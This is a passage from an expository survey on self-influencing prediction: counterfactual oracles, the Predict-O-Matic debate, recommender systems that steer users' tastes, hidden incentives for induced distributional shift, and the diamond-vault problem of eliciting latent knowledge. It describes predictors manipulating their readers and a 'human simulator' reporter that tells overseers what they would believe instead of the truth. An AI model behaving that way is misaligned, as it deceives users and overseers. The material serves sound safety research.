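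*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the principle with a diagram of two worlds, one in which people read the oracle's answer and one in which nobody does. The oracle is scored only on the world in which nobody reads the answer. Nothing that happens in the other world can change the score, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that world. Giving readers a false belief therefore no longer helps the oracle score better.

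This requires erasure to be complete. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong's condition is that, given erasure, every outcome has the same probability whatever the oracle predicted. A leaked answer would violate this condition. The oracle must also treat each question separately. If it optimized its score over many turns, it could use an answer that people read today to make tomorrow's erased turn easier to predict.

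Erasure also has a practical drawback, because when an answer is erased, the people who asked don't see it, even if it would have been a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so its users always see the answer. The oracle then depends on that model to work out what would have happened without an answer.

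### What the counterfactual answer tells its user

Armstrong reads the answer as what would have happened "had we not seen" the prediction. This is easier to interpret than a self-fulfilling prediction, because people can know what the answer means without understanding the whole feedback loop.

A counterfactual oracle suits questions about dangers particularly well. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. If an oracle warns that a dam will fail, engineers repair the dam and it holds. An oracle trying to give an answer that comes true would have to avoid that warning, but a counterfactual oracle can give it.

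But the counterfactual oracle's answer does not forecast what will happen once people have read it. In the simulation, its answer is 1, and the average outcome after people see a 1 is 2. Someone who took the answer for an ordinary forecast would underestimate the outcome by 1 on average. Without an explanation, the answer is misleading, although the mistake does not improve the oracle's score.

Armstrong suggests asking for both kinds of prediction and comparing them, since a large gap means the ordinary prediction could be manipulative. But the gap measures influence, which isn't always manipulative. A well-founded warning about a dam would also produce a large gap between what happens if people read it and what happens if they don't.

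Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world", because it assumes that nobody reads it, and anyone who reads it knows that this is false. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. If the oracle declines to answer, the chance is 40 percent. But if it announces 40 percent, confidence falls and the true chance becomes about 31 percent. Announcing 31 percent lowers the chance to about 23 percent, and repeating the process leads to 10 percent, a fixed point where the announced and true chances match. 80 and 90 percent are also fixed points, though the slightest error at 80 percent leads away from it.

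An oracle that picks one of these numbers decides something about the founder's future that her question gave it no grounds to decide. Heitzig is mainly concerned about this decision, more than the influence itself, because a capable system could learn to decide in favor of outcomes it prefers. The proposed remedy is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities under a rule that leaves it no choice. The set must contain the chance of success if the set is announced, if a reader takes any narrower answer from it, and if no answer is given. It must contain no other probabilities, and the oracle must report the smallest set that meets these conditions.

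The startup's range runs from 10 to 40 percent if the oracle may report only unbroken ranges and the reaction to a range always falls among the reactions to the single numbers in it. This leaves out the optimistic fixed points, because someone who starts at 40 percent never reaches them. Another version of the rule includes every fixed point and gives a range from 10 to 90 percent. In Heitzig's model, uncertainty unsettles the founder, and hearing this wider range leaves her with a chance of about 41 percent. Both versions require estimating how people would react to answers the oracle never gives, which Heitzig lists as an open problem.

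### Several oracles at once

A counterfactual oracle can also fail when other oracles are in use. Suppose several groups each build one to predict the stock market, and each group erases some of its oracle's answers at random. When one group erases an answer, the other groups' answers are still public and move prices. Each oracle therefore learns from outcomes that other oracles influenced. If they all work alike, each is in effect learning from its own influence.

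The size of the problem is easy to calculate in Armstrong's simulated world. Suppose there are two identical oracles, each with its own one in ten chance of erasure, and people react to either answer in the same way. When the first oracle's answer is erased, the second one's is public nine times out of ten. The oracles settle where their answer *x* equals the average outcome on erased turns:

*x* = 0.9 × (average outcome after *x*) + 0.1 × 1.

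An oracle that starts at the correct answer of 1 drifts to about 3.8, close to the deluded oracle's 4. Adding more oracles makes it even rarer for every answer to go unseen.

If all the groups used the same random draw, every answer would disappear on the same turns and both oracles would go back to 1. Competing companies would have to agree to this, and anyone who built another oracle without joining the agreement would bring the problem back.

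### Does a predictor need to know about itself?

The deluded oracle influenced its world without representing that influence. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story that the researcher Abram Demski published on the forum LessWrong in October 2019, started a long argument about whether a much more capable predictor could do the same. In the story, a machine whose training rewards accuracy answers questions about almost anything. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise. An engineer is unsure how the machine deals with its own influence. A mathematician explains that learning need not lead to a self-fulfilling prediction, because the predictions could also cycle or wander forever.

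Two days later, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (Maxwell, 2019) argued that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling predictions by default. Maxwell compared the machine to a dualist, someone who thinks of the mind as separate from the physical world. The machine's model of the world might include a box called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but it would treat that box like any other object, with nothing to identify the box as the machine itself.

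Maxwell also pointed out that a prediction cannot be among the data used to compute it, because it doesn't exist yet. He imagined a stock analyst who is about to publish a column saying that a company is overvalued. The analyst realizes that the column would make investors sell, so the company would no longer be overvalued, and looks for a different column that would still be true after publication. A plain predictor doesn't take this extra step of checking a prediction against its own effects, and it has no reputation to protect if its forecast turns out wrong.

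A predictor that treated its own next answer as relevant might try to simulate itself, and the simulated predictor would do the same, and so on. Maxwell expected this to end in a crash or a much cruder model of the predictor, which would be useless but not necessarily dangerous.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that training tends to favor simple networks. A network that contained both the machinery for making predictions and a separate description of that machinery would store the same information twice. It would be simpler to use the machinery itself as the description, and then the network would in effect identify itself with the box. Maxwell answered that a learning system does not automatically know how it works. People have brains but still have to discover how brains work by observation. A program that compresses files has no special advantage when it compresses its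 own code.

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about training. Maxwell assumed the machine was trained on a fixed set of past events, while Finnveden assumed it was scored on events that its published predictions could affect. Finnveden added that developers might reward a machine for influencing those events while thinking they were training an ordinary predictor.

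Self-knowledge would not by itself make a predictor choose answers for their effects. Treutlein and Hudson consider an oracle that models its influence correctly but was trained on historical data, where optimizing that influence was never rewarded. They describe it as a game in which one part of the system adjusts the prediction to match the system's beliefs, and another adjusts those beliefs to account for the prediction. The game settles only at fixed points, and it has no mechanism for selecting one fixed point over another.

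### Kosoy's model

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, replied to Maxwell with a small model. In each round, a machine predicts A or B. A happens 99 percent of the time when the machine predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The machine treats the probability of A as constant and unaffected by its predictions. It updates its estimate of that probability after each outcome and predicts A with a probability close to the estimate.

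If the machine predicts A in a share *q* of rounds, A happens in a share 0.99*q*. The estimate can stop falling only when *q* = 0.99*q*, which means *q* = 0, so the machine eventually almost always predicts B. This happens because predictions of B are slightly more reliably self-fulfilling than predictions of A, even though the machine has no model of itself and no preference for B.

Kosoy's result concerns the limit, and this machine would take extremely long to approach it because each new outcome counts for less as the record grows. Halving the expected share of A predictions takes roughly 10³⁰ times as many rounds as the machine has already played. A machine that used only its latest large batch of outcomes would halve the share after about 69 updates. So how a predictor weighs past outcomes can matter more than whether it has a self-model.

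### Belief in a predictor that is never wrong

Maxwell later found a weakness in his own case. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that a predictor can make self-fulfilling prophecies without self-awareness if it believes there is some system whose predictions always come true. That system could be a different machine or the predictor itself, seen from outside as a mysterious box.

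Suppose predictor A forecasts by drafting a story about the future and revising it until it is as plausible as possible. A predicts that the owner of Armstrong's company will ask predictor B about next year's profit, and A's data suggest that B is never wrong. A draft in which B answers $50,000 and the company earns $100,000 is therefore implausible, so A changes one of the two figures. Changing B's answer may change what the owner does, and then A has to revise the draft again. A stops revising when B's answer causes the outcome it predicts, as when B answers zero and the owner closes the company, or B answers ten million dollars and the owner takes the gamble. Keeping many drafts and discarding the implausible ones would have the same result. A then reports one of the surviving drafts as its forecast, without having represented itself.

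Maxwell concedes that this wouldn't always happen, because revising one part of a story can make another part less plausible. But self-fulfilling stories would be among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find them.

A commenter's example shows how a strange belief could confirm itself in this way. In the example, a predictor crudely models the box that delivers its answers as making whichever self-fulfilling prediction leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how well the owner protects them, which depends on what the box predicts. A low estimate would lead the owner to neglect the records and rely on paper, which needs paperclips. The predictor therefore predicts that the box will give the lowest estimate that would come true, and outputs that estimate. The estimate is accurate, and giving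 it confirms the predictor's belief about the box, even though the predictor has no goal of producing paperclips.

A predictor can also reach a self-fulfilling forecast by simulating itself. Suppose it simulates a copy of itself with less computing power, which simulates a still weaker copy, until the innermost one crashes. The copy above it predicts what happens if the machine gives no forecast, the next copy up predicts what happens after that forecast, and so on. In the earlier example of an event where only a forecast of 40 is correct, the answers are 20, 30, 35, 37.5 and so on, approaching 40. Asking the same machine repeatedly, with its last answer included in the new data, would produce the same sequence. So would two machines that have no information about themselves but receive each other's predictions.

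Maxwell's remedy resembles the counterfactual oracle. Users would first ask what will happen if everyone ignores this prediction and those of any similar machine, and then what will happen if they take a particular action. The answer to the second question can still reflect the machine's influence. If people mostly take that action when the machine has recommended it, the answer will describe those cases. One commenter suggested asking only about actions that people will take at once, before any further prediction can reach them. Even then, a predictor scored on the option people choose can gain by lying about the others, as the hospital example showed.

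### Later tests with trained networks

Demski's story is fiction, and most of the replies describe imagined algorithms. They show that certain combinations of learning, search and belief would produce self-fulfilling predictions even if the predictor had no self-awareness, but not that training produces those combinations.

Hudson tested part of this with small neural networks, which learned to steer simulated users toward predictable options. Networks first trained on historical data showed much the same main pattern, so earlier training on prediction alone didn't prevent steering once training rewarded influence. Hudson suggests that the problem reinforces itself, because as a network's predictions about an option get worse, it gains more from steering users away from that option and less from correcting the predictions. However, the training calculation already included the networks' influence,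 so they didn't have to discover it or form a model of themselves.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) is closer to the dispute between Maxwell and Hubinger, although it studies how language models describe their own behavior, not how they forecast events. Each model described itself in much the same way when researchers asked repeatedly, but different models also gave similar descriptions. A model's description predicted other models' behavior nearly as well as its own. According to the paper, this is because models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for tracking its own tendencies.

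This looks more like Maxwell's box, seen from outside, than like a network that uses its own machinery as its self-model. Hubinger could still be right about the machinery, since a network may use information about itself that it leaves out of its descriptions.

The researchers also trained each of four models on records of its own measured behavior. The models learned to predict that behavior, but the training changed how they behaved. After a single round, a model's self-description could therefore be accurate only about the model as it was before the training.

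## Recommendation systems that learn to predict clicks

Capable oracles are still mostly a proposal, but a simpler kind of predictor already influences what billions of people see. Social media feeds largely choose their content by predicting what each user will click, watch or share. Users see only the order of the items, not the predictions, but that order can still change what they do.

A simple click predictor works in a loop:

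1. A user opens the app, and the system gathers what it knows about that user, such as past clicks, and a list of items it could show.
2. It estimates the probability that the user will click on each item.
3. It shows the items with the highest estimates.
4. It records which of them the user clicks and which the user ignores.
5. Training adjusts the predictor so that its estimates fit these records better, and the loop starts again.

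The records cover only the items the system showed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), a theoretical analysis, describes a system with two items. Once the system has learned that a user prefers one of them, it recommends that item more often, so more and more of its data concern that item. In the paper's model, a system that recommends certain items aggressively also makes users prefer a narrower range over time.

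### Learning the users or steering them

A click predictor's error can fall because it learns more about its users or because the users become easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first *learning* and the second *steering*.

Suppose a user clicks on 80 percent of the gardening videos at the top of her feed. A click counts as 1 and no click as 0, and the error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the result. A predictor that has no data about her and estimates 50 percent has an error of 0.25. Once it has learned to estimate 80 percent, its error is 0.16. No other estimate has a lower error, because the remaining error comes from her unpredictability. But if months of gardening videos change her so that she clicks on 95 percent of them, an estimate of 95 percent has an error of only 0.0475.

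A predictor that steers a user's behavior can look inaccurate at first. Suppose a user clicks on gardening videos 80 percent of the time. Predicting 95 percent gives an expected squared error of 0.1825, which is worse than the 0.16 from honestly predicting 80 percent. But if the higher estimate puts more gardening videos in her feed and she comes to click on them 95 percent of the time, the error drops to 0.0475. Engineers would reject this predictor if they compared errors today but keep it if they compared errors next month.

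The average error can also fall without anybody's habits changing, if the users who are hardest to predict get bored and leave.

Someone who clicks 5 percent of the time is as easy to predict as someone who clicks 95 percent of the time. A predictor selected purely for accuracy could therefore gain as much from making people indifferent as from making them enthusiastic, whereas a system rewarded for clicks would gain more from making them enthusiastic.

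Ordinary supervised training treats the recorded clicks as fixed, so it rewards the predictor only for learning to predict them. The recommendations may still change the users, but training doesn't reward the predictor for that change.

### Hidden incentives to change users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how that protection can fail. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change an algorithm causes in its own data. They say an incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve performance, and hidden if the algorithm would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Engineers who don't realize that their training method is hiding an incentive may reveal it by changing the method.

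Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of adding an *outer loop*, a process that runs many learners side by side and selects among them. They mainly used population-based training, which at regular intervals replaces the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best-performing fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

They began with two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive its training revealed. In one, a predictor guesses two numbers each round. Both vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the guess for one number is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removes a source of error in the next.

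In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Training counted only the immediate reward, so Krueger and colleagues wanted the agent to defect.

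Without an outer loop, the basic learners almost always did what the researchers intended. With one, predictors often guessed above 0.5 and agents often cooperated, even though the researchers had not changed the measure of performance. This was especially common when the population was large and selection was frequent. Timing partly explains this. If selection happens every ten rounds and uses the score from the tenth, it favors a learner that made a sacrifice in the ninth.

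The timing of selection does not explain why cooperation also survived when selection took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues describe five agents that all cooperate and score 0. If one starts to defect, it scores 0.5, and the procedure replaces one of the others with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy scores 0.5 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector scores −0.5. The procedure then replaces the original defector with a copy of the newer one, and the other three agents continue to cooperate.

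The incentive can also show up without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 such runs, though only from specially chosen starting conditions. It usually repeated its last move, so its value estimate for cooperating reflected the reward for having cooperated before.

### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round, the program draws a user, with loyal types more likely to be drawn. A small neural network estimates which article the user will click, and the site uses these estimates to choose its top article. That type of user becomes more interested in the top article's topic, which imitates the finding that people judge a story to be more accurate if they have seen it before. The type's loyalty also rises or falls with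 its interest in the top article.

The researchers designed this simulation so that every recommender changes its users, then tested whether selection would increase the change. They compared groups of 20 recommenders with and without an outer loop that selected for accuracy every ten rounds, and repeated the comparison 20 times. With selection, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred rounds, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

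A more accurate recommender might change its users more as a by-product of its accuracy, so recommenders need to be compared at equal accuracy. Those from the outer loop had changed their users more than the others had when accuracy was above 60 percent, but less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. The results held as long as the site began with a roughly even mix of users and that mix changed faster than individual users' interests did.

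### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, one round at a time. If a learner makes a sacrifice to get a more predictable environment, the next learner to use that copy gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors the sacrifice.

In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. On the simulated news site, context swapping made no significant difference to how much selection changed the users. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies become less alike as their users change, so the best predictions for one copy may be wrong for another.

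A company can create an outer loop without any special algorithm. If it tests two recommenders on separate groups of users for several weeks and keeps the more accurate one, each recommender's accuracy score partly reflects how it has changed its own group. Reassigning users every day would remove most of that influence on the scores, but it would also make slow effects, including harmful ones, harder to notice.

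Krueger and colleagues describe their unit tests as the first published method for checking whether a learning algorithm reveals such incentives. Later research has dealt more with what recommenders do when designers openly reward long-run effects, and with how much ranking changes real people. It is still an open question whether selection for accuracy has made the users of any real platform easier to predict.

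### Recommenders trained for long-run engagement

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning to maximize a user's total engagement over time. Such a system may contain a click predictor, but it is not a pure predictor because it chooses items based on their expected effect on total engagement. Its incentive to change users follows directly from this objective.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated how recommenders change users' tastes, representing tastes as directions on a circle. Users whose tastes point in certain directions choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The researchers trained one recommender for immediate engagement and another for total engagement over a longer period. Both shifted users' tastes toward one region of the circle, but the recommender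 trained for long-term engagement shifted them much more.

Engagement figures reflect people's tastes at the moment they choose, so these figures alone would not reveal a problem. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored the chosen items by the users' original tastes and by the tastes the users would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Scored by current tastes | Scored by original tastes | Scored by tastes after random recommendations |
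|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, with all three scores as the objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender scored highest when people's choices were judged by their current tastes, but about zero when those choices were judged by the tastes they had at the start. Including the other two scores in training reduced engagement and kept tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive, and they note that real settings may differ. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

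Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a simpler example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points when it first shows him some. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points each time it shows him more. If the system's score is its total over more than two steps, it scores highest by converting him. Training it to consider only the next step would remove this incentive, but Carroll and colleagues warn that a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence people. In the 2022 simulation, too, the recommender trained for immediate engagement changed users' tastes.

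### How much order matters to real people

The evidence for hidden incentives and induced changes in taste comes from simulations. Experiments with real people have measured how strongly ranking affects what they do.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested how changes to a web search page affect what people click. They personally recruited 85 people, who installed a browser extension and searched as usual between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension randomly left the page alone or altered it before it appeared, for example by swapping the first two results or hiding advertisements. This added a delay of about 40 milliseconds, and feedback from an initial trial gave no sign that people noticed the changes. The researchers analyzed 45,625 clicks, 98.9 percent of them on Google.

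People clicked Google's top result 43 percent of the time in its usual place and 24 percent of the time one place lower, a relative drop of 44 percent. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. Ads and shopping boxes draw away further clicks. On the few searches where Google displayed a shopping box, the top result got 66 percent fewer clicks when it was moved down one place and shown with the usual ads and box than when it stayed on top without them.

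Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orders they tried were close to performatively stable, so retraining a predictor on the resulting clicks would give little reason to change the order. But the result Google had ranked first got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there. The clicks therefore reflected both what people were looking for and where the results appeared.

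An earlier study of search advertising supports this. In *Performative Power* (2022), an ad in the top slot received 0.0048 more clicks per showing than one in the second slot, an increase of about 21 percent. These studies measured immediate choices, so they can't establish whether ranking changes what people like.

Displayed predictions can also affect how people rate something they have already experienced. Some sites predict the rating a user will give a film and show it to them. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites experiments from 2003 and 2013 in which seeing such a prediction shifted people's own ratings toward it. Measuring a site's accuracy by those ratings would overestimate how well it predicts users' uninfluenced opinions.

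### Experiments on social media feeds

Longer experiments have examined political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active US users of X to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Some participants already used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

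Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and made some opinions more conservative. The share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6 to 25.2 percent, and the share with a negative view of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky rose from 33.4 to 40.9 percent. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, although that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants. Neither change affected party identification or hostility between the parties.

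The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference. It may also help explain why earlier experiments that replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones found no political effects. An algorithm's effects can persist after it is switched off, so switching it off may be a poor way to measure them.

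In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a browser extension to test alternative feed rankings with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A control group kept the normal ranking, and each of the other groups got one of five alternatives, such as promoting posts that showed compassion or adding news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. An earlier ten-day experiment that moved hostile posts down on X had found a change of 2.1 points.

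These effects are small, but the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones. The changes in time spent are better evidence about steering. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If X's ranking had already shaped its users to spend as much time there as possible, changes by outsiders should not have increased that time. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume platforms have found the best available balance between business and social benefit.

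None of these experiments measured whether users became easier to predict. A direct test would assign people to different recommenders for several months and then give everyone the same random recommendations. Researchers could train a new predictor on each group's clicks and compare the errors. Platforms have the means to run a similar test. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment at Netflix that promoted different categories of program to eight groups of about a million users each for five weeks.

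### Whether a changed taste is a false belief

A recommender that changes people's tastes may be manipulating them without deceiving them, even if its training rewards the change. Deception requires a false belief, and someone can come to love gardening videos without being mistaken about anything.

However, many tastes depend on beliefs. Bob enjoys conspiracy theories because he thinks they are true, and the simulated news site models people who find a story more credible after seeing it repeatedly. If an outer loop kept a recommender because people who believe a false story click more predictably, that recommender would be practicing functional deception, even though it only estimated clicks and other people wrote the story.

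People can also form false beliefs about what is available. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, users form expectations about future recommendations from what they have already seen, and adapt their tastes to match. A jazz fan whose feed never includes jazz may conclude that nobody is making good new jazz and lose interest. The fan could form this false belief even if every item in the feed were accurate, and it would make their clicks easier to predict.

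Users may also misjudge where their tastes came from. A user may see a feed full of gardening videos as evidence of a lifelong interest when the feed created much of that interest. The lender who treats the risk of default as a fixed trait of the borrower makes a similar mistake. Not every user makes this mistake. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites surveys in which people report choosing what they consume strategically, and models users who ignore some recommendations to keep their tastes from drifting.

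A recommender's score does not distinguish between these cases. Carroll and colleagues use a single variable for everything that affects how a person judges the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They point out that the mathematics of Bob's example would stay the same if the influence were one that most people would welcome. Selection that rewards changing a user's tastes would therefore also reward giving the user false beliefs whenever false beliefs improved the score more.

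The field experiments provide little evidence about false beliefs. The opinions that changed on X combine values with beliefs about facts, and Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether people became less accurate. Stray and colleagues tested knowledge of the news, and none of their five rankings significantly affected it, including the one that added news.

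## A machine that reports what people would believe: the diamond vault

A recommender predicts what people will click. A system can also learn to predict how people would answer a question. If users take that prediction as the answer to the question, it can mislead them without influencing the outcome. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explore this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond.

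### The predictor and the reporter

An AI system protects the diamond by operating the vault's machinery. Its central component is a predictor that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries them out. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can watch the predicted footage and judge whether it looks good. The system searches for sequences whose predicted footage people would approve of.

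Footage can look good even when the diamond is gone, for instance because a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must account for the thief and the picture. Information that the system uses but does not output is called latent knowledge. Getting the system to report it is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The engineers therefore add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer, but they hope it will also answer correctly in cases that people can't judge.

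Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* predicts what a person who saw the footage and the actions would conclude, and gives that as its answer even if the predictor's information shows that the conclusion is wrong.

### No errors in a hundred cases

Suppose people label 100 cases, including ten in which a thief covers the lens so clumsily that the edge of the picture shows.

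| Case | Number labelled | Diamond | Footage | Human answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | 60 | In the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | 30 | Gone | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Clumsy picture | 10 | Gone | Diamond and a paper edge | No | No | No |
| Perfect picture | 0 | Gone | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer all 100 labelled cases correctly and differ only when the picture is perfect. If each gives its answer a probability of 99 percent, each has an average negative log-likelihood of −ln 0.99, or about 0.010. Training lowers this number, but the number is the same for both reporters and so favors neither. More cases of the kinds already labelled would leave them tied. Adding perfect pictures would favor the human simulator, because the people labelling them would answer yes.

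A single labelling mistake is enough to give the human simulator a lower average loss than the direct translator. If one of the ten pictures fooled the people who labelled it, a human simulator that predicts this mistake still has an average loss of 0.010. The direct translator gives the mistaken label a probability of only 1 percent, so its loss on that case is 4.6 and its average rises to about 0.056.

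*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both results. If evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will reproduce the evaluators' judgments rather than report its own. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such a system. One of the paper's examples is a model that labels code as correct or faulty. Engineers can label ordinary code reliably, but those labels don't determine whether the model will report faults too subtle for them to find.

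The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems can't guarantee honesty, though such training could still produce an honest system. Honesty here means reporting the answer to which the system assigns the highest probability. A direct translator is honest in this sense, but it would still give a false answer if the thief had fooled the predictor too.

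The results also apply to systems without goals. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) proposes separating facts from people's claims in the training data. Bengio expects that the resulting system will sometimes withhold what it knows but will not lie when it is confident.

### Which reporter is easier to learn

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so which reporter training produces depends largely on which is simpler. The direct translator seems simpler, because it only has to look up what the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator needs a model of how people reason. Engineers could increase the direct translator's advantage by penalizing complexity.

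Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a predictor that represents the world very differently from how we do. If the predictor keeps track of objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it keeps track only of atoms, the translator also has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in a vault. The translator can become more and more complicated as predictors grow, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator becomes simpler than the translator.

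Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite some contrary evidence from earlier experiments, in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of the errors in those labels. But they expect errors that follow a simple pattern, such as agreeing with the user, to persist.

### Three more repairs

Christiano and colleagues reject a repair if they can describe any coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore show that a repair is not guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice.

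**A trusted person who knows the truth can label the cases.** This person operates the vault, tries to fool the other viewers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, but a viewer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this viewer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

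The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a viewer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It matches every label the operator can produce and fails only when the AI system exploits something no person would think of, such as an obscure fact about transistors. AI assistants could teach the operator more, but the predictor might still learn things faster than anyone could explain them to people.

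Penalizing reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late would seem to favor the direct translator over the human simulator. The predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can finish predicting the footage. Suppose a thief covers the lens with a picture and takes the diamond, and the picture tears much later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to wait for the rest of the footage to learn whether viewers will see the tear.

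But suppose another thief first installs a perfect picture, and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the predictor has computed the picture's effect, it has established that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter can save time by answering yes as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that viewers will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty may favor a reporter that uses it.

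Engineers could look for inconsistent answers by comparing two nearly identical thefts, one with the edge of the picture showing and one without. A reporter that mentions only the theft with the visible edge looks suspicious. The counterexample is a reporter whose answers are consistent in every way people can check, though some are false. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this counterexample "very far from watertight", because appearing consistent might take more computation than answering honestly. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50 percent that a solution exists for even the worst case.

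### Finding what a model represents as true

Later experiments test whether researchers can recover the truth from a language model when human labels are missing or wrong. An early one, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), used models that gave untruthful answers when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers trained probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity) on easy questions that the models answered truthfully. To a significant extent, these probes also identified the truth on hard questions that the models answered falsely.

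Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models without any labels known to be correct. Their method starts with a few random true-or-false labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, searching for a set in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. Llama 3 models trained on these labels were as accurate as models trained on correct ones, on math problems and on a test of common misconceptions. The method was right 80 percent of the time when picking which of two blog posts a man had written, while people were right 60 percent of the time.

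The misconceptions result is encouraging, because a simulator of the average person would have repeated them. But people's beliefs are also fairly coherent. In the vault, "the diamond is there" and "a viewer would think the diamond is there" could each give a consistent set of labels, and coherence alone would not favor the first. The method also fails if the model has no reason to pick out the intended concept. Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one mentioning the sun, without telling the model, and the method did no better than chance.

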